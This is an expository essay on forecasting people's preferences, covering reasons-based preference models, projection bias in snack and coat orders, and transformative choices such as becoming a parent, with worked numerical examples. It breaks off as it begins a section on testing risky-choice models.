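Schwarz's other example shows how a property can be a good reason and still mislead a forecaster. You carry an umbrella because it is raining, but the rain matters to you only because you want to stay dry and the umbrella will keep you dry. A model that treats rain as the property you care about would fit your behaviour on ordinary days, but it would wrongly predict that you will carry an umbrella on a wet day when your whole route is under cover. A forecaster should therefore build a reasons structure from properties the person wants for their own sake, and model her beliefs about how to get them separately. The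 fruit example avoids this difficulty because the guests can see what they are getting.

### Whether the ranking stays fixed

Dietrich and List treat the ranking of bundles as stable and attribute changes of preference to changes in which properties matter. This can account for a good deal. In one of their examples, a person ranks cakes by whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy:

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }.

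The empty bundle stands for a cake with none of the properties that matter. If both healthiness and sweetness matter to her, she prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one. If only sweetness matters, she prefers the sweet one. Someone recovering from gallstones may similarly start choosing food that is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

But with this ranking, she can never come to prefer an unsweetened cake to an equally healthy sweet one, because she prefers the sweet cake if sweetness matters to her and is indifferent if it doesn't. Yet people do stop liking sweet things. Rationality does not seem to require anyone to rank bundles of properties the same way for life, and it would be surprising if human psychology made it impossible to change that ranking.

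A modeller could keep the ranking fixed by adding another property, such as being sickly, that begins to matter at some point. Or she could make the person's age a context property that always matters, so that sweetness can affect the ranking differently at 20 and at 50. Either addition would fit the change after it had happened, but with age in every bundle, choices at 20 would no longer support any prediction about choices at 50. Stigler and Becker's assumption of fixed tastes raised the same difficulty. Assuming a fixed ranking is most useful over periods when a person's tastes change little.

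### Evidence from real choices and from psychology

Dietrich and List's fruit choosers are invented, and their 2016 paper does not test the predictors on data. The paper does show how the theory could represent effects that psychologists have found, including the attraction effect. In its simplified account of that effect, a person chooses the option that dominates the most other options on the menu. Anyone choosing this way in Huber and colleagues' experiment would always take the target, but the decoy raised the target's share only modestly. Representing this modest rise would require further assumptions about how many people choose this way, or how often, because the theory specifies which options a person may choose but not how likely she is to choose them.

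Framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same options, raise a separate difficulty. Buchak describes an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, they tend to prefer the gamble to a certain loss of 400 lives. Dietrich and List can represent this by treating "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different properties that always occur together, with the wording determining which one matters. Schwarz is not entirely convinced, because if properties depend on wording, a full account of what will happen may no longer determine an option's properties. A forecaster using this explanation would need to know both what the options are and how somebody will describe them.

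When two explanations fit the same choices, Dietrich and List recommend looking at other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons or how their brains respond to particular properties. They also favour explanations in which few properties matter and those properties change little between contexts, though these aims can conflict. In Coco's case, the natural explanation uses fewer properties, but the equivalent explanation uses the same ones in every context.

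Dietrich and List expect psychologically realistic explanations to predict better, because an explanation that fits past choices by coincidence is more likely to fail in a new context. This is plausible, and the red cup is a good example, but the necessary evidence may be hard to get. They suggest that people may know which properties they care about better than they know what makes them care. If so, Coco could truthfully report that he wanted the biggest fruit without knowing that the smell of chocolate had anything to do with it. The courageous predictor needs the right list of such triggers, and Coco's testimony is least reliable about them.

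An experiment might do better than an interview. If Coco ignores size when there is no chocolate, he may be unable to say afterwards which fruit was the biggest, whereas he should remember if he always pays attention to size but doesn't mind it in those baskets. This test would work only if caring about a property involves noticing it. Dietrich and List leave that open, since their theory is compatible with several psychological accounts of salience, including attention, emotional response and simple awareness. Varying the smell without changing the fruit would be more directly useful to a forecaster, because it would show whether Coco also takes the largest fruit when he can smell chocolate from the next room.

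## Ordering snacks while hungry: preferences tied to a passing state

In Dietrich and List's example, the smell of chocolate changes what Coco takes by making him hungry. Hunger passes within hours, so someone who orders food in advance may be hungry when she orders but not when she eats, or the reverse. Her order then depends on what she expects to want later. A forecaster who assumes the order matches what she will prefer will repeat any mistake in her expectation.

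### Two choices a week apart

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 people at various workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. They could choose a healthy snack (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy one (crisps, nuts or one of two kinds of chocolate bar). Some people chose just after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The experimenters told half of each group that the snack would arrive just after lunch and the other half that it would arrive late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50.

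A week later the experimenters came back at the promised time and let everyone choose again. They did not mention the earlier order, and they showed anyone who asked about it a list of names only.

| When ordering | At delivery | Ordered an unhealthy snack (%) | Took an unhealthy snack on the day (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78 | 92 |
| Sated | Hungry | 56 | 88 |
| Hungry | Sated | 42 | 82 |
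| Sated | Sated | 26 | 70 |

The figures in the last column result from people changing their minds. Among people who had ordered fruit, 82 per cent of those who were hungry on the day switched to an unhealthy snack, as did 62 to 69 per cent of those who were sated. At most 8 per cent of any group switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit.

People did allow for their future hunger when ordering. Expecting to be hungry raised the share of unhealthy orders by 30 percentage points among people who were full when they ordered and by 36 points among those who were hungry. But being hungry when ordering also raised the share, by 16 to 22 points, even though that hunger would have passed by the time the snack came.

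Choices changed even more between ordering and taking the snacks, and hunger cannot explain most of that change. People in the last group were sated both times, so their appetite when ordering was a good guide to their appetite later, yet the share choosing unhealthy snacks rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to an immediacy effect, in which people give extra weight to whatever they get at once. Suppose fruit brings a benefit of 25 on the day and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 on the day and 100 later, and a person halves every benefit that is not immediate. With the snacks in front of her, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. A week earlier she halves everything, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100. She may know that she will want the chocolate, and order fruit in the hope of restraining herself. Read and van Leeuwen compare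 such people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette.

The orders were therefore a poor guide to what people took. Predicting that everyone would keep to their order would have been right for about 125 of the 200 people. Predicting that everyone would take something unhealthy would have been right for 166, but a forecaster would have needed to know about the immediacy effect to think of predicting this.

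### A formula for the effect of present hunger

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the utility of consuming *c* in state *s*. Someone who is now in state *s*′ forecasts that utility as

forecast = (1 − *a*) × *u*(*c*, *s*) + *a* × *u*(*c*, *s*′).

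The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 her forecast is correct, and at 1 she expects her tastes to stay as they are now.

Suppose *a* is 0.5. A chocolate bar is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is sated, and an apple is worth 4 in both states. If she is hungry when she orders but will be sated when the snack arrives, she forecasts a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for the chocolate, more than the apple's 4, so she orders the chocolate. When it arrives, it is worth only 2 to her, and she would rather have the apple.

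If she orders while sated for a time when she will be hungry, she again forecasts 6 and orders the chocolate, but this time she will want it. With these values, the bias makes hungry people order wrongly whenever *a* is above 0.25, but sated people only when it is above 0.75.

The formula is a bridging assumption that greatly reduces how much a forecaster has to observe. Ten levels of hunger make 100 combinations of hunger when ordering and hunger when eating, and without the formula each combination could have its own preference. The formula lets the forecaster predict all of these preferences from the value of each snack at the ten levels, plus *a*.

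The forecaster can also use it to correct a preference recorded at the wrong moment. Suppose a hungry person says that the chocolate will be worth 6 to her after lunch. If the forecaster knows that it is worth 10 to her now and that *a* is 0.5, he can calculate that it will be worth (6 − 0.5 × 10) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 after lunch, and correctly predict that the person will prefer the apple.

This works much less well if the forecaster sees only an order. An order for chocolate shows that the person's forecast was above 4, which would be true for any after-lunch value above −2, so the forecaster learns almost nothing about whether she will want the chocolate then. The correction also depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 0.7, the hungry person will say 7.6, and a forecaster who assumes 0.5 will correct this to 5.2 and wrongly predict that she will take the chocolate.

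### Correcting the snack orders

We can try the correction on the Amsterdam orders. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the two groups whose hunger was the same both times as showing people's true preferences, so 78 per cent of hungry people and 26 per cent of sated people prefer an unhealthy snack. Hungry people ordering for a sated moment chose one 42 per cent of the time, which is 31 per cent of the way from 26 to 78. Sated people ordering for a hungry moment chose one 56 per cent of the time, which is 42 per cent of the way from 78 to 26. The two results, 31 and 42 per cent, are similar, but they are only rough estimates of *a* because the formula combines utilities rather than shares of a group.

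Predicting what people took on the day is a harder test. For those who ordered while sated and were hungry at delivery, the correction raises the forecast from 56 to 78 per cent, closer to the 88 per cent who took an unhealthy snack. For those who ordered while hungry and were sated at delivery, it lowers the forecast from 42 to 26 per cent, but 82 per cent took one. Removing the effect of present hunger makes this forecast worse because that hunger had happened to offset part of the immediacy effect.

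This does not exactly refute the model, because Loewenstein and colleagues assume that a person's true preferences are consistent over time and that only her forecasts are wrong, and so leave out the immediacy effect. Their correction estimates what people would order in advance if they judged their future hunger accurately. A canteen manager deciding how many chocolate bars to stock needs to predict what people will take, and so has to model both effects.

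### Coats bought on cold days

The same formula applies to durable goods. Suppose a coat is worth $1 on an average day and $3 on a very cold one, and will last for 100 days of average weather. Without projection bias, a shopper values it at $100 whatever the weather on the day she orders. With *a* at 0.5, on a very cold day she expects each later day's use to be worth $2, so she will pay up to $200 and may regret it when the weather turns mild. On a warm day she undervalues the coat. But a shopper who can look at the catalogue many times needs only one cold day to buy it, and undoing a purchase is usually harder than making one. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people will on average buy too many durable goods.

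Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested this on catalogue orders of cold-weather items. They estimated that customers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder. If that increase is proportional, a return rate of 10 per cent would rise to about 10.4 per cent, a small change for such a large drop in temperature. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because cold days tend to follow one another. A customer who orders on a cold day should soon get some use out of the item, so if she had judged its value correctly she would be, if anything, less likely to return it.

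A large bias can have only a small effect on returns, because many people who overvalue a coat will still think it worth keeping or won't bother to post it back. When the researchers fitted a simple version of the model to the orders, they estimated *a* at roughly 0.5.

Customers also return coats because of something they learn when the parcel arrives, such as that the sleeves are too short. This alone would not link returns to the temperature on the day of the order, but it could if cold days attract a different kind of customer, such as first-time buyers who are less sure of their size. Ruling this out requires comparing customers with similar histories, or orders that the same customer placed in different weather. Learning is a much less plausible explanation for the snack orders, because office workers already know what apples and chocolate bars taste like.

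A customer might also order a coat on a freezing day because she expects the whole winter to be freezing. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket orders for an outdoor cinema, distinguish this mistake about future conditions from projection bias, which is a mistake about future tastes. They also discuss salience, the possibility that the situation at the time of choosing draws attention to some options or outcomes. Loewenstein and colleagues say it would make little difference to their model if people misjudged their future state rather than how it would affect their tastes. That seems right for predicting orders but not for preventing mistakes, because an accurate weather forecast would help a customer who expects too cold a winter, but not one who knows how cold it will be and overestimates how much she will value the coat.

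Evidence from sales of household appliances suggests that attention plays a part. In their working paper *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables* (2024), Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues report that an online retailer sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy days. Weather had no effect on sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather, so people probably weren't just shopping more because it was too hot to go out. On hot days people also searched less before buying an air conditioner, and the extra purchases were of less efficient models. Bonan and colleagues think that models of memory and attention can explain this pattern. But people who are too hot may also want relief that week, which is a good reason not to spend long comparing energy labels. An air conditioner is useful as soon as it arrives, so these sales are weaker evidence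 of a mistake than a returned coat is.

### Measuring the state

A forecaster who wants to correct a recorded preference has to know what state the person was in. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, which puts anyone who had skipped lunch in the wrong group. People who are hungry late in the afternoon may also be tired or bored, which could also affect their orders. The Amsterdam results therefore show an effect of ordering late in the afternoon, which hunger plausibly explains. Researchers can much more easily look up the temperature on the day of an order, but they still don't know whether the customer was shivering at a bus stop or sitting by a radiator.

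The effect also appears with other foods and when people have to pay. De-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, auctioned cheese to hungry and sated participants. The hungry participants were willing to pay a higher premium, whether the cheese was for a future occasion when they would be hungry or one when they would be sated.

Knowing that someone is hungry may not be enough to predict which snack they will choose, because hunger affects people differently. *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* (2024) describes the literature as mixed, with some studies finding that hungry people choose more indulgent food and others not finding this. It reports that the effect depends on how much a person cares about healthy eating. An average correction for hunger would therefore be too large for some people and too small for others, so a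 forecaster would need to know how much each person values the snack when hungry and when not.

### Whether the bias is stable

Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment on coffee mugs that allows another rough estimate of *a*. People tend to value an object more once they own it. On average, owners of a mug asked $6.37 for it, while people without one offered $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, even though the experimenters paid them for accurate guesses. If people guess by imagining themselves in the other position, these answers imply an *a* of 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for buyers.

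These values are very close to each other and not far from those for coats and snacks. But they come from three different kinds of data, and the mug guesses were about other people. Loewenstein and colleagues regard a single *a* as too restrictive for a general definition of the bias. A single *a* would mean that people who have never taken cocaine can predict how they would feel when addicted as well as they can predict how they will feel when thirsty. It would also rule out someone who predicts her hungry preferences well when sated but her sated preferences badly when hungry.

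Some findings do not fit any *a* between 0 and 1. Read and van Leeuwen cite experiments by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same food or music. Projection bias always has the opposite effect, making people expect too little change in their tastes. Noise may be another exception. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to find it increasingly irritating. A correction estimated from hunger would make predictions worse in both cases.

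People may also correct for the bias themselves. Some shoppers know that they buy too much on an empty stomach, so they eat first or stick to a list. Loewenstein and colleagues assume for simplicity that nobody is aware of the bias, though they accept that a model that includes such awareness might sometimes describe behaviour better. If a hungry shopper has removed two items from her basket for this reason, a forecaster who applies the standard correction will be correcting for her hunger a second time.

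The forecaster's own state can also affect the prediction. The Decision Lab's *Why do we think our current preferences will remain the same* describes a 2024 experiment by Benjamin Bushong and Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch in which well-rested participants substantially overestimated how willing tired workers would be to keep working. A well-rested manager planning a night shift could make the same mistake, even with accurate information about how tired the staff will be.

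The best way to find out whether *a* is stable for a particular person is to record her forecasts and later choices several times in both states. This is easy with hunger, which returns every day, but impossible with a change that happens once and lasts, such as becoming a parent.

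## Becoming a parent: choices that change what the chooser prefers

A hungry shopper has been full many times before, so she has some idea of what she will want after lunch. Someone deciding whether to have a first child has never been a parent, and any change in what she cares about may last for the rest of her life. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could only learn by having it and changes their core preferences. She argues that nobody can rationally choose such an experience based on what they think it will be like.

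### Paul's argument

Guides for prospective parents encourage people to picture life with and without a child and ask which would be happier. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) treats this as an everyday version of choosing by expected utility. Paul's objection has five steps.

1. People who decide this way are choosing by what it would be like for them to have a child.
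2. They cannot know what that is like until they have one.
3. They therefore cannot know, even roughly, how good or bad it would be for them.
4. Choosing by expected utility requires at least a rough value for each outcome.
5. So they cannot rationally decide this way, whether they end up choosing a child or a childless life.

The second and third steps rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that before leaving, Mary could not have known whether she would find red delightful or terrifying, or how strong the feeling would be.

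Choosing is even harder when the choice may change a person's core preferences. A woman who now ranks her career above family life may rank them the other way round once she becomes a parent. She cannot work out the later ranking from her present one. Even if she could foresee it, she would still have to decide which of the two should guide her choice.

Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how likely each outcome is, such as maximin, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules still require the chooser to assign a value to each outcome. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin to decide whether to order steak because she has eaten good and bad steaks before. If she has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, she can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as outcomes, but she doesn't know how delicious or disgusting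 it would be.

Paul accepts that people can rationally have a child because they need an heir or more help on the farm, and she takes no view on whether having children is right or wrong. Her argument is about first children. One contributor to *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion with Paul and the psychologist Paul Bloom, objected that many childless people have spent a lot of time with younger siblings, nieces and nephews. Paul agreed that matters are less clear for second and third children. But she thinks looking after someone else's child is a different kind of experience, partly because it does not bring the hormonal changes of new parenthood.

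The third step seems the weakest. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in 2015 that someone can learn how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. A person who has never had a kidney stone has excellent reasons to expect to hate having one. Whether this is also true of parenthood depends on how much people's reactions to it vary, and they vary much more than reactions to kidney stones.

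### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own answer is to base the choice on whether the person wants to discover what the experience is like. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, cannot judge how much she will like it, but she can ask whether she wants to find out how it tastes. A prospective parent can likewise ask whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like and who she would become. Paul calls the value of such a discovery revelatory value, and allows that it can be high even if the experience makes the person less happy.

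Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), see a tension in this answer. Paul holds that an authentic choice draws on imagining what each outcome would be like, but a person can want to discover something without being able to imagine it. They also report Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson's objection that Paul sets aside values that do not depend on how an outcome feels, such as moral values, yet the value of discovery seems to be one of them.

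A more practical difficulty is that the discovery comes early, while parenthood lasts for decades. Someone who tries durian and dislikes it loses very little, so curiosity is a good enough reason to try it. A prospective parent has to weigh her curiosity against years of a life she may or may not enjoy, and she can't do that because she doesn't know how much she would value that life. Knowing how curious a woman is may help a forecaster predict whether she will have a child, but it is little help in predicting what she will prefer afterwards.

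### What other parents can tell her

A prospective parent could rely on people who already have children. Paul imagines sorting parents into those who are better off and those who are worse off for having had a child, and childless people into those who are better off and those who are worse off for not having had one. If most parents were better off and most childless people worse off, having a child would seem rational.

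The surveys Paul cites do not support this. Several found that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with life than other people, and one analysis found no group of parents with higher emotional well-being than non-parents. Another study found that fathers were more satisfied with life but mothers were not. Paul concludes that someone who trusted the balance of this evidence would have to stay childless, even if they had always believed a child would make them happy. She finds it bizarre to set one's own feelings aside when making this decision.

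This is an objection to basing the decision on statistics alone. It does not show that they are inaccurate, so a forecaster can still use them to predict how satisfied a new mother will be. A separate weakness is that the surveys compare how parents feel with how other people feel, rather than with how the same parents would have felt without children.

Paul's other objection, which matters more for prediction, is that existing research does not show which characteristics make someone likely to be happy as a parent. A woman therefore does not know which of her friends' experiences apply to her. Using their testimony requires the bridging assumption that she will react as parents who resemble her in certain respects did, and someone has to specify those respects.

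Parents also testify after their preferences have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a survey in which about a fifth of parents regretted having children. The other four-fifths were presumably judging by what they cared about as parents. Their answers are good evidence of what someone will prefer once she is a parent, but weaker evidence that having a child would satisfy the preferences she has now.

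### Treating the unknown value as a probability

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts that a prospective parent doesn't know how much she will value having a child, but he treats this like any other uncertainty. He divides the outcome "I have a child" into finer ones, such as "I have a child and its utility for me is 2" and "I have a child and its utility for me is 4". Each finer outcome's description includes its utility, so she only needs to know how likely each one is.

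In Strohmaier and Messerli's illustration, 40 per cent of parents give having children a utility of 2 and 60 per cent give it 4. If the prospective parent resembles them, her expected utility from having a child is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. If she gives a childless life a utility of 3, she should have a child. But if 60 per cent of parents gave having children 2 and 40 per cent gave it 4, her expected utility would be 2.8 and she should not. The recommendation therefore depends on which parents she counts as similar to herself.

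Yoaav Isaacs objects that we cannot simply average other people's utilities. In standard decision theory, a person's utilities have no natural unit, so halving them all leaves her preferences unchanged, including those between gambles. If we halve the utilities of the larger group, their 4 becomes a 2 and the average falls from 3.2 to 2. The recommendation switches to staying childless, although nobody's preferences have changed. Pettigrew's method therefore needs a scale on which one parent's 4 means the same as another's. A forecaster who averages questionnaire ratings from 1 to 10 is assuming that people use the scale in the same way.

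In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew also addresses which preferences should count, and proposes a weighted average of the utilities a person had in the past, has now and may have later. Strohmaier and Messerli apply this to Anne, who used to dream of starting a family but would now rather travel. She expects to prefer family life again if she has a child.

| | Weight | Utility of settling down with a child | Utility of travelling |
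|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

With these weights, Anne should travel. If she moved more than 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her future self, she should settle down. Pettigrew thinks people should give more weight to selves who share more of their memories and values, but he accepts that rationality places few strict limits on the weights. Isaacs thinks only Anne's present utilities should count.

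Pettigrew's theory is about how Anne should choose. To predict what she will actually do, a forecaster would need to know how much weight she gives her future self and what she expects that self to want. To predict what she will prefer as a mother, the forecaster would need the utilities of her other two selves only as evidence about those of her future self.

### Asking whether the unknown value could matter

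Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, leave the unknown value out and check whether it could change the result. Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.40, her finances 0.35 and what parenthood would be like 0.25. Her partner very much wants a child, so that consideration scores 1 for having a child and 0 against. Her finances score 0.5 each way. Without the unknown value, the totals are:

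- having a child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575
- staying childless: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

If parenthood turned out to be as bad as the scale allows, staying childless would gain the remaining 0.25 and reach 0.425, still less than 0.575. She can therefore rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like. In general, the unknown value can reverse the ranking only if its weight exceeds the gap between the known totals, which here is 0.40.

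The result depends on how clearly the known considerations favour one option. If her partner's wishes and her finances both favour a child by only 0.6 to 0.4, the known totals are 0.45 and 0.30. The unknown 0.25 could then reverse the ranking.

To find out what weights people use, Reuter and Messerli asked 53 childless people to rate six considerations for this decision. On average, what parenthood would feel like received 17 per cent of the total weight, compared with 20 per cent for discussing it with a partner and 19 per cent for financial costs. Reuter and Messerli did not ask whether each consideration counted for or against having a child, so they went through all 32 combinations in which the five known considerations each counted entirely one way or the other. On average, the known considerations settled the ranking in about 65 per cent of these combinations.

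That figure doesn't estimate how many real decisions are settled, because it gives every combination the same probability, and a person's goals and her partner's wishes may well favour the same side. It also leaves out considerations that favour one side only slightly, which makes decisions look more settled than they are.

Paul would question the upper limit on the unknown value, because she argues that what it is like to have a child could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. To change the result in the example, parenthood would have to count against having a child by more than 1.6, since 0.175 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.575. Only the decision to stop the scale at 1 rules this out. Daniel Villiger's *Rational transformative decision-making* (2023) tries to limit the danger for people who want the transformative outcome, using what they know from their own past decisions and from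 other people's testimony.

The reported weights may also be misleading. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* argues that people often give more weight to considerations they can assess. Someone who cannot tell what parenthood would be like may give it a low weight even though she cares about it a great deal. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a ranking is still possible as long as the true weight is below 0.5. This is correct, but when the five known considerations have equal weights, an unknown weight between 0.375 and 0.5 allows a ranking in only 2 of the 32 combinations.

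The bias matters less if the aim is to predict the decision itself. If people neglect what they cannot assess both when they fill in a questionnaire and when they decide, their reported weights may predict their choices quite well. The same weights would poorly predict how they judge the choice later, when they know what parenthood is like. Strohmaier and Messerli report that people who already had children gave similar weights, which suggests that parenthood does not change the weights much. But the survey did not follow anyone from before a birth to after it, so the parents may have differed from the childless respondents before they had children.

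### Whether people forecast these experiences any worse

Paul's argument suggests that people should be especially bad at predicting how they will feel after a transformative experience. Mathony and Messerli tested this in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022), using existing studies of happiness forecasts. In a typical study, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, such as a football match or a medical diagnosis, and others report how happy they are afterwards. The difference between the two averages measures the error.

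Mathony and Messerli began with 84 studies that other researchers had collected. They excluded studies of particular emotions and studies of experiences that were not clearly either transformative or non-transformative. This left four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of other experiences, with 4,104. The average error was 0.706 standard deviations for the transformative experiences and 0.697 for the others. They had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.24 as negligible, and this one was about 0.01.

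This conclusion rests on only four studies of transformative experiences, and another four might have given a noticeably different average. The statistical test also seems to have treated each participant, rather than each study, as an observation, so it probably makes the result look more precise than it is. Mathony and Messerli ignored whether people had predicted too much happiness or too little, so two groups could have the same average error while making opposite mistakes.

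Using happiness as the measure raises another problem, because Paul thinks an experience can be valuable for what it reveals even if it makes someone less happy. A tired parent may also report low happiness and still strongly prefer having the child. Mathony and Messerli acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants imagined the event from their own point of view, as Paul's argument requires, or reasoned from what they knew about other people.

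Even if the result holds, it does not show that people can foresee what parenthood will be like. An error of 0.7 standard deviations is fairly large, and the comparison suggests that people are about equally poor at predicting more familiar events. Mathony and Messerli suggest two reasons on a poster about the study: the same biases may affect both kinds of prediction, and people may remember past experiences too inaccurately to benefit from them.

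Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes one such bias. When people estimate how happy a blind person is, they tend to imagine becoming blind rather than being blind. A prospective parent may similarly picture the first weeks with a newborn and pay too little attention to later years. If most people make this mistake to a similar degree, a forecaster could correct for it, as with a hungry shopper's order.

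Better evidence would come from following the same people through the change. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to find out whether they feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. Parents could feel this and still have predicted their later preferences correctly, so testing the predictions would require recording them before the birth.

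### How preferences move

The models discussed so far take the later preferences as given or leave them out. Other models are meant to describe how preferences change. Changes that come from new information are the easiest to predict. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer one of them as soon as she learns that it has won. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a change in a derived preference. Her fundamental preference, for winning over losing, has not changed.

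Richard Jeffrey's decision theory handles such cases with conditional preferences. It gives every proposition a probability and a desirability, which is roughly how much a person would welcome the news that the proposition is true. When she learns something, she adopts the preferences she already had conditional on its being true.

Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that her relationship will last, whether or not she has a child. For her, having a child has a desirability of 10 if the relationship lasts and −6 if it ends, while staying childless has a desirability of 4 and 2 respectively. The averages are 2 for having a child and 3 for staying childless, so she prefers to stay childless. If she then becomes certain that the relationship will last, she compares 10 with 4 and prefers to have a child. A forecaster who had asked her for the four desirabilities in advance could have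 predicted this change if he also knew what she would learn.

The method assumes that the news does not alter the four numbers. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who loses interest in parties after a letter tells her that someone she loved has died. The letter changes what she fundamentally wants, without telling her anything about parties that would make them less worth attending. Her earlier conditional preferences may not show this change. Paul expects a first child to have a similar effect. Richard Bradley has extended Jeffrey's theory to allow for changes in desire, but the modeller has to supply the initial change before the theory can determine how the person's other preferences should adjust.

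Strohmaier and Messerli's own model also covers whether a preference changes. Two students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. During their medical training, both see a patient die, and the experience inclines them both towards physics. Doyle switches and Paris does not. The model explains this by how committed each student is to the original preference, meaning how much it takes to change it. The experience has an intensity of 7, which exceeds Doyle's commitment of 6 but not Paris's of 8.

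Commitment to a preference, meaning how hard it is to change, is different from the preference's strength. Most people would do very little to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to make them prefer the smaller sum. A fickle lover may want someone desperately on Monday and lose interest by Wednesday.

Changing one preference can force changes in others, so the model compares the experience's intensity with the total commitment to all the preferences the person would have to give up. Suppose a third student ranks medicine first, biology second and physics third. Her commitment is 6 for medicine over physics, 3 for medicine over biology and 2 for biology over physics. To put physics above medicine and keep a consistent ranking, she also has to give up at least one of the other two preferences. Moving physics to the top gives up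 the least total commitment, 6 + 2 = 8. An experience of intensity 7 will therefore not change her mind, although it changed Doyle's and he had the same commitment to medicine over physics.

To predict with the model, a forecaster has to know which preference the experience will favour, how intense it will be, and how committed the person is to every preference it might disturb. The forecaster also has to measure intensity and commitment on the same scale. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest measuring intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, but they accept that it would be very hard to measure separately from its effect on preferences. They regard the model as a hypothesis until somebody observes these changes in preference.

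A forecaster who infers the students' commitments from who switched has only restated what happened. He can test the model by applying those commitments to another event. Paris's reaction shows that her commitment is at least 7, so if it stays the same, an experience of intensity 5 should not make her switch either. She might or might not switch after an experience of intensity 10.

The intensity of having a first child is one thing Paul says nobody can know beforehand, but a forecaster may not need to know it exactly. If similar parents report intensities between 5 and 9, the forecaster can expect a woman whose commitment to putting her career first is 10 to keep that preference, and one whose commitment is 4 to lose it. For a woman at 7, other parents' reports would not be enough to predict whether her preference will change.

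## Choices between gambles: testing whether fitted models work in new settings

Forecasts about gambles are much quicker to test than forecasts of what someone will want as a parent, which take years to check and yield only one case per parent. A gamble is a list of prizes with a probability for each, so an experimenter can invent thousands of new ones and compare a model's predictions with what people choose. People often face risky choices in daily life, such as whether to take out insurance or buy a phone that might go on sale tomorrow (*Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions*, TU Darmstadt, 2024), and researchers have long used equivalent gambles to study them.

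Gambles also avoid a problem that McFadden's team had with BART, when the team's list of a journey's properties left out something that put people off walking to the stations. Prizes and probabilities describe a gamble completely, so a new gamble differs from the old ones only in known numbers. If a model fitted to some gambles fails on others, either its formula is wrong or something has changed about the people or how the experimenter questioned them.

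A researcher can test a model by fitting it to some of the problems in a study and predicting the answers to the rest. The population, the payment and the range of prizes are then much the same for both sets of problems. She can also fit the model to one study and predict the answers in another, where all of these may differ. Forecasts about unfamiliar situations usually resemble this second test, but most published tests of risky-choice models have used data from a single study.

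### Two theories of what a gamble is worth

Expected utility theory weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. In a simple version, a prize of *z* dollars has the utility *z*ᵃ, and *a* is the only number to estimate. Suppose people say that a 50 per cent chance of $10 is worth as much to them as $3 for certain. Economists call the $3 the gamble's certainty equivalent. A value of 0.576 for *a* fits this answer, because $10 then has a utility of 3.77, and half of that is 1.88, the utility of $3.

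The same *a* gives a prediction for every other gamble. A 10 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5.62 + 0.9 × 3.77 = 3.95. That is the utility of $10.87, so the theory predicts that people will value the gamble at about that amount.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, treats losses differently from gains and replaces each probability with a decision weight. In a common version, the weight on the larger prize is

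w(*p*) = δ*p*ᵞ / [δ*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ].

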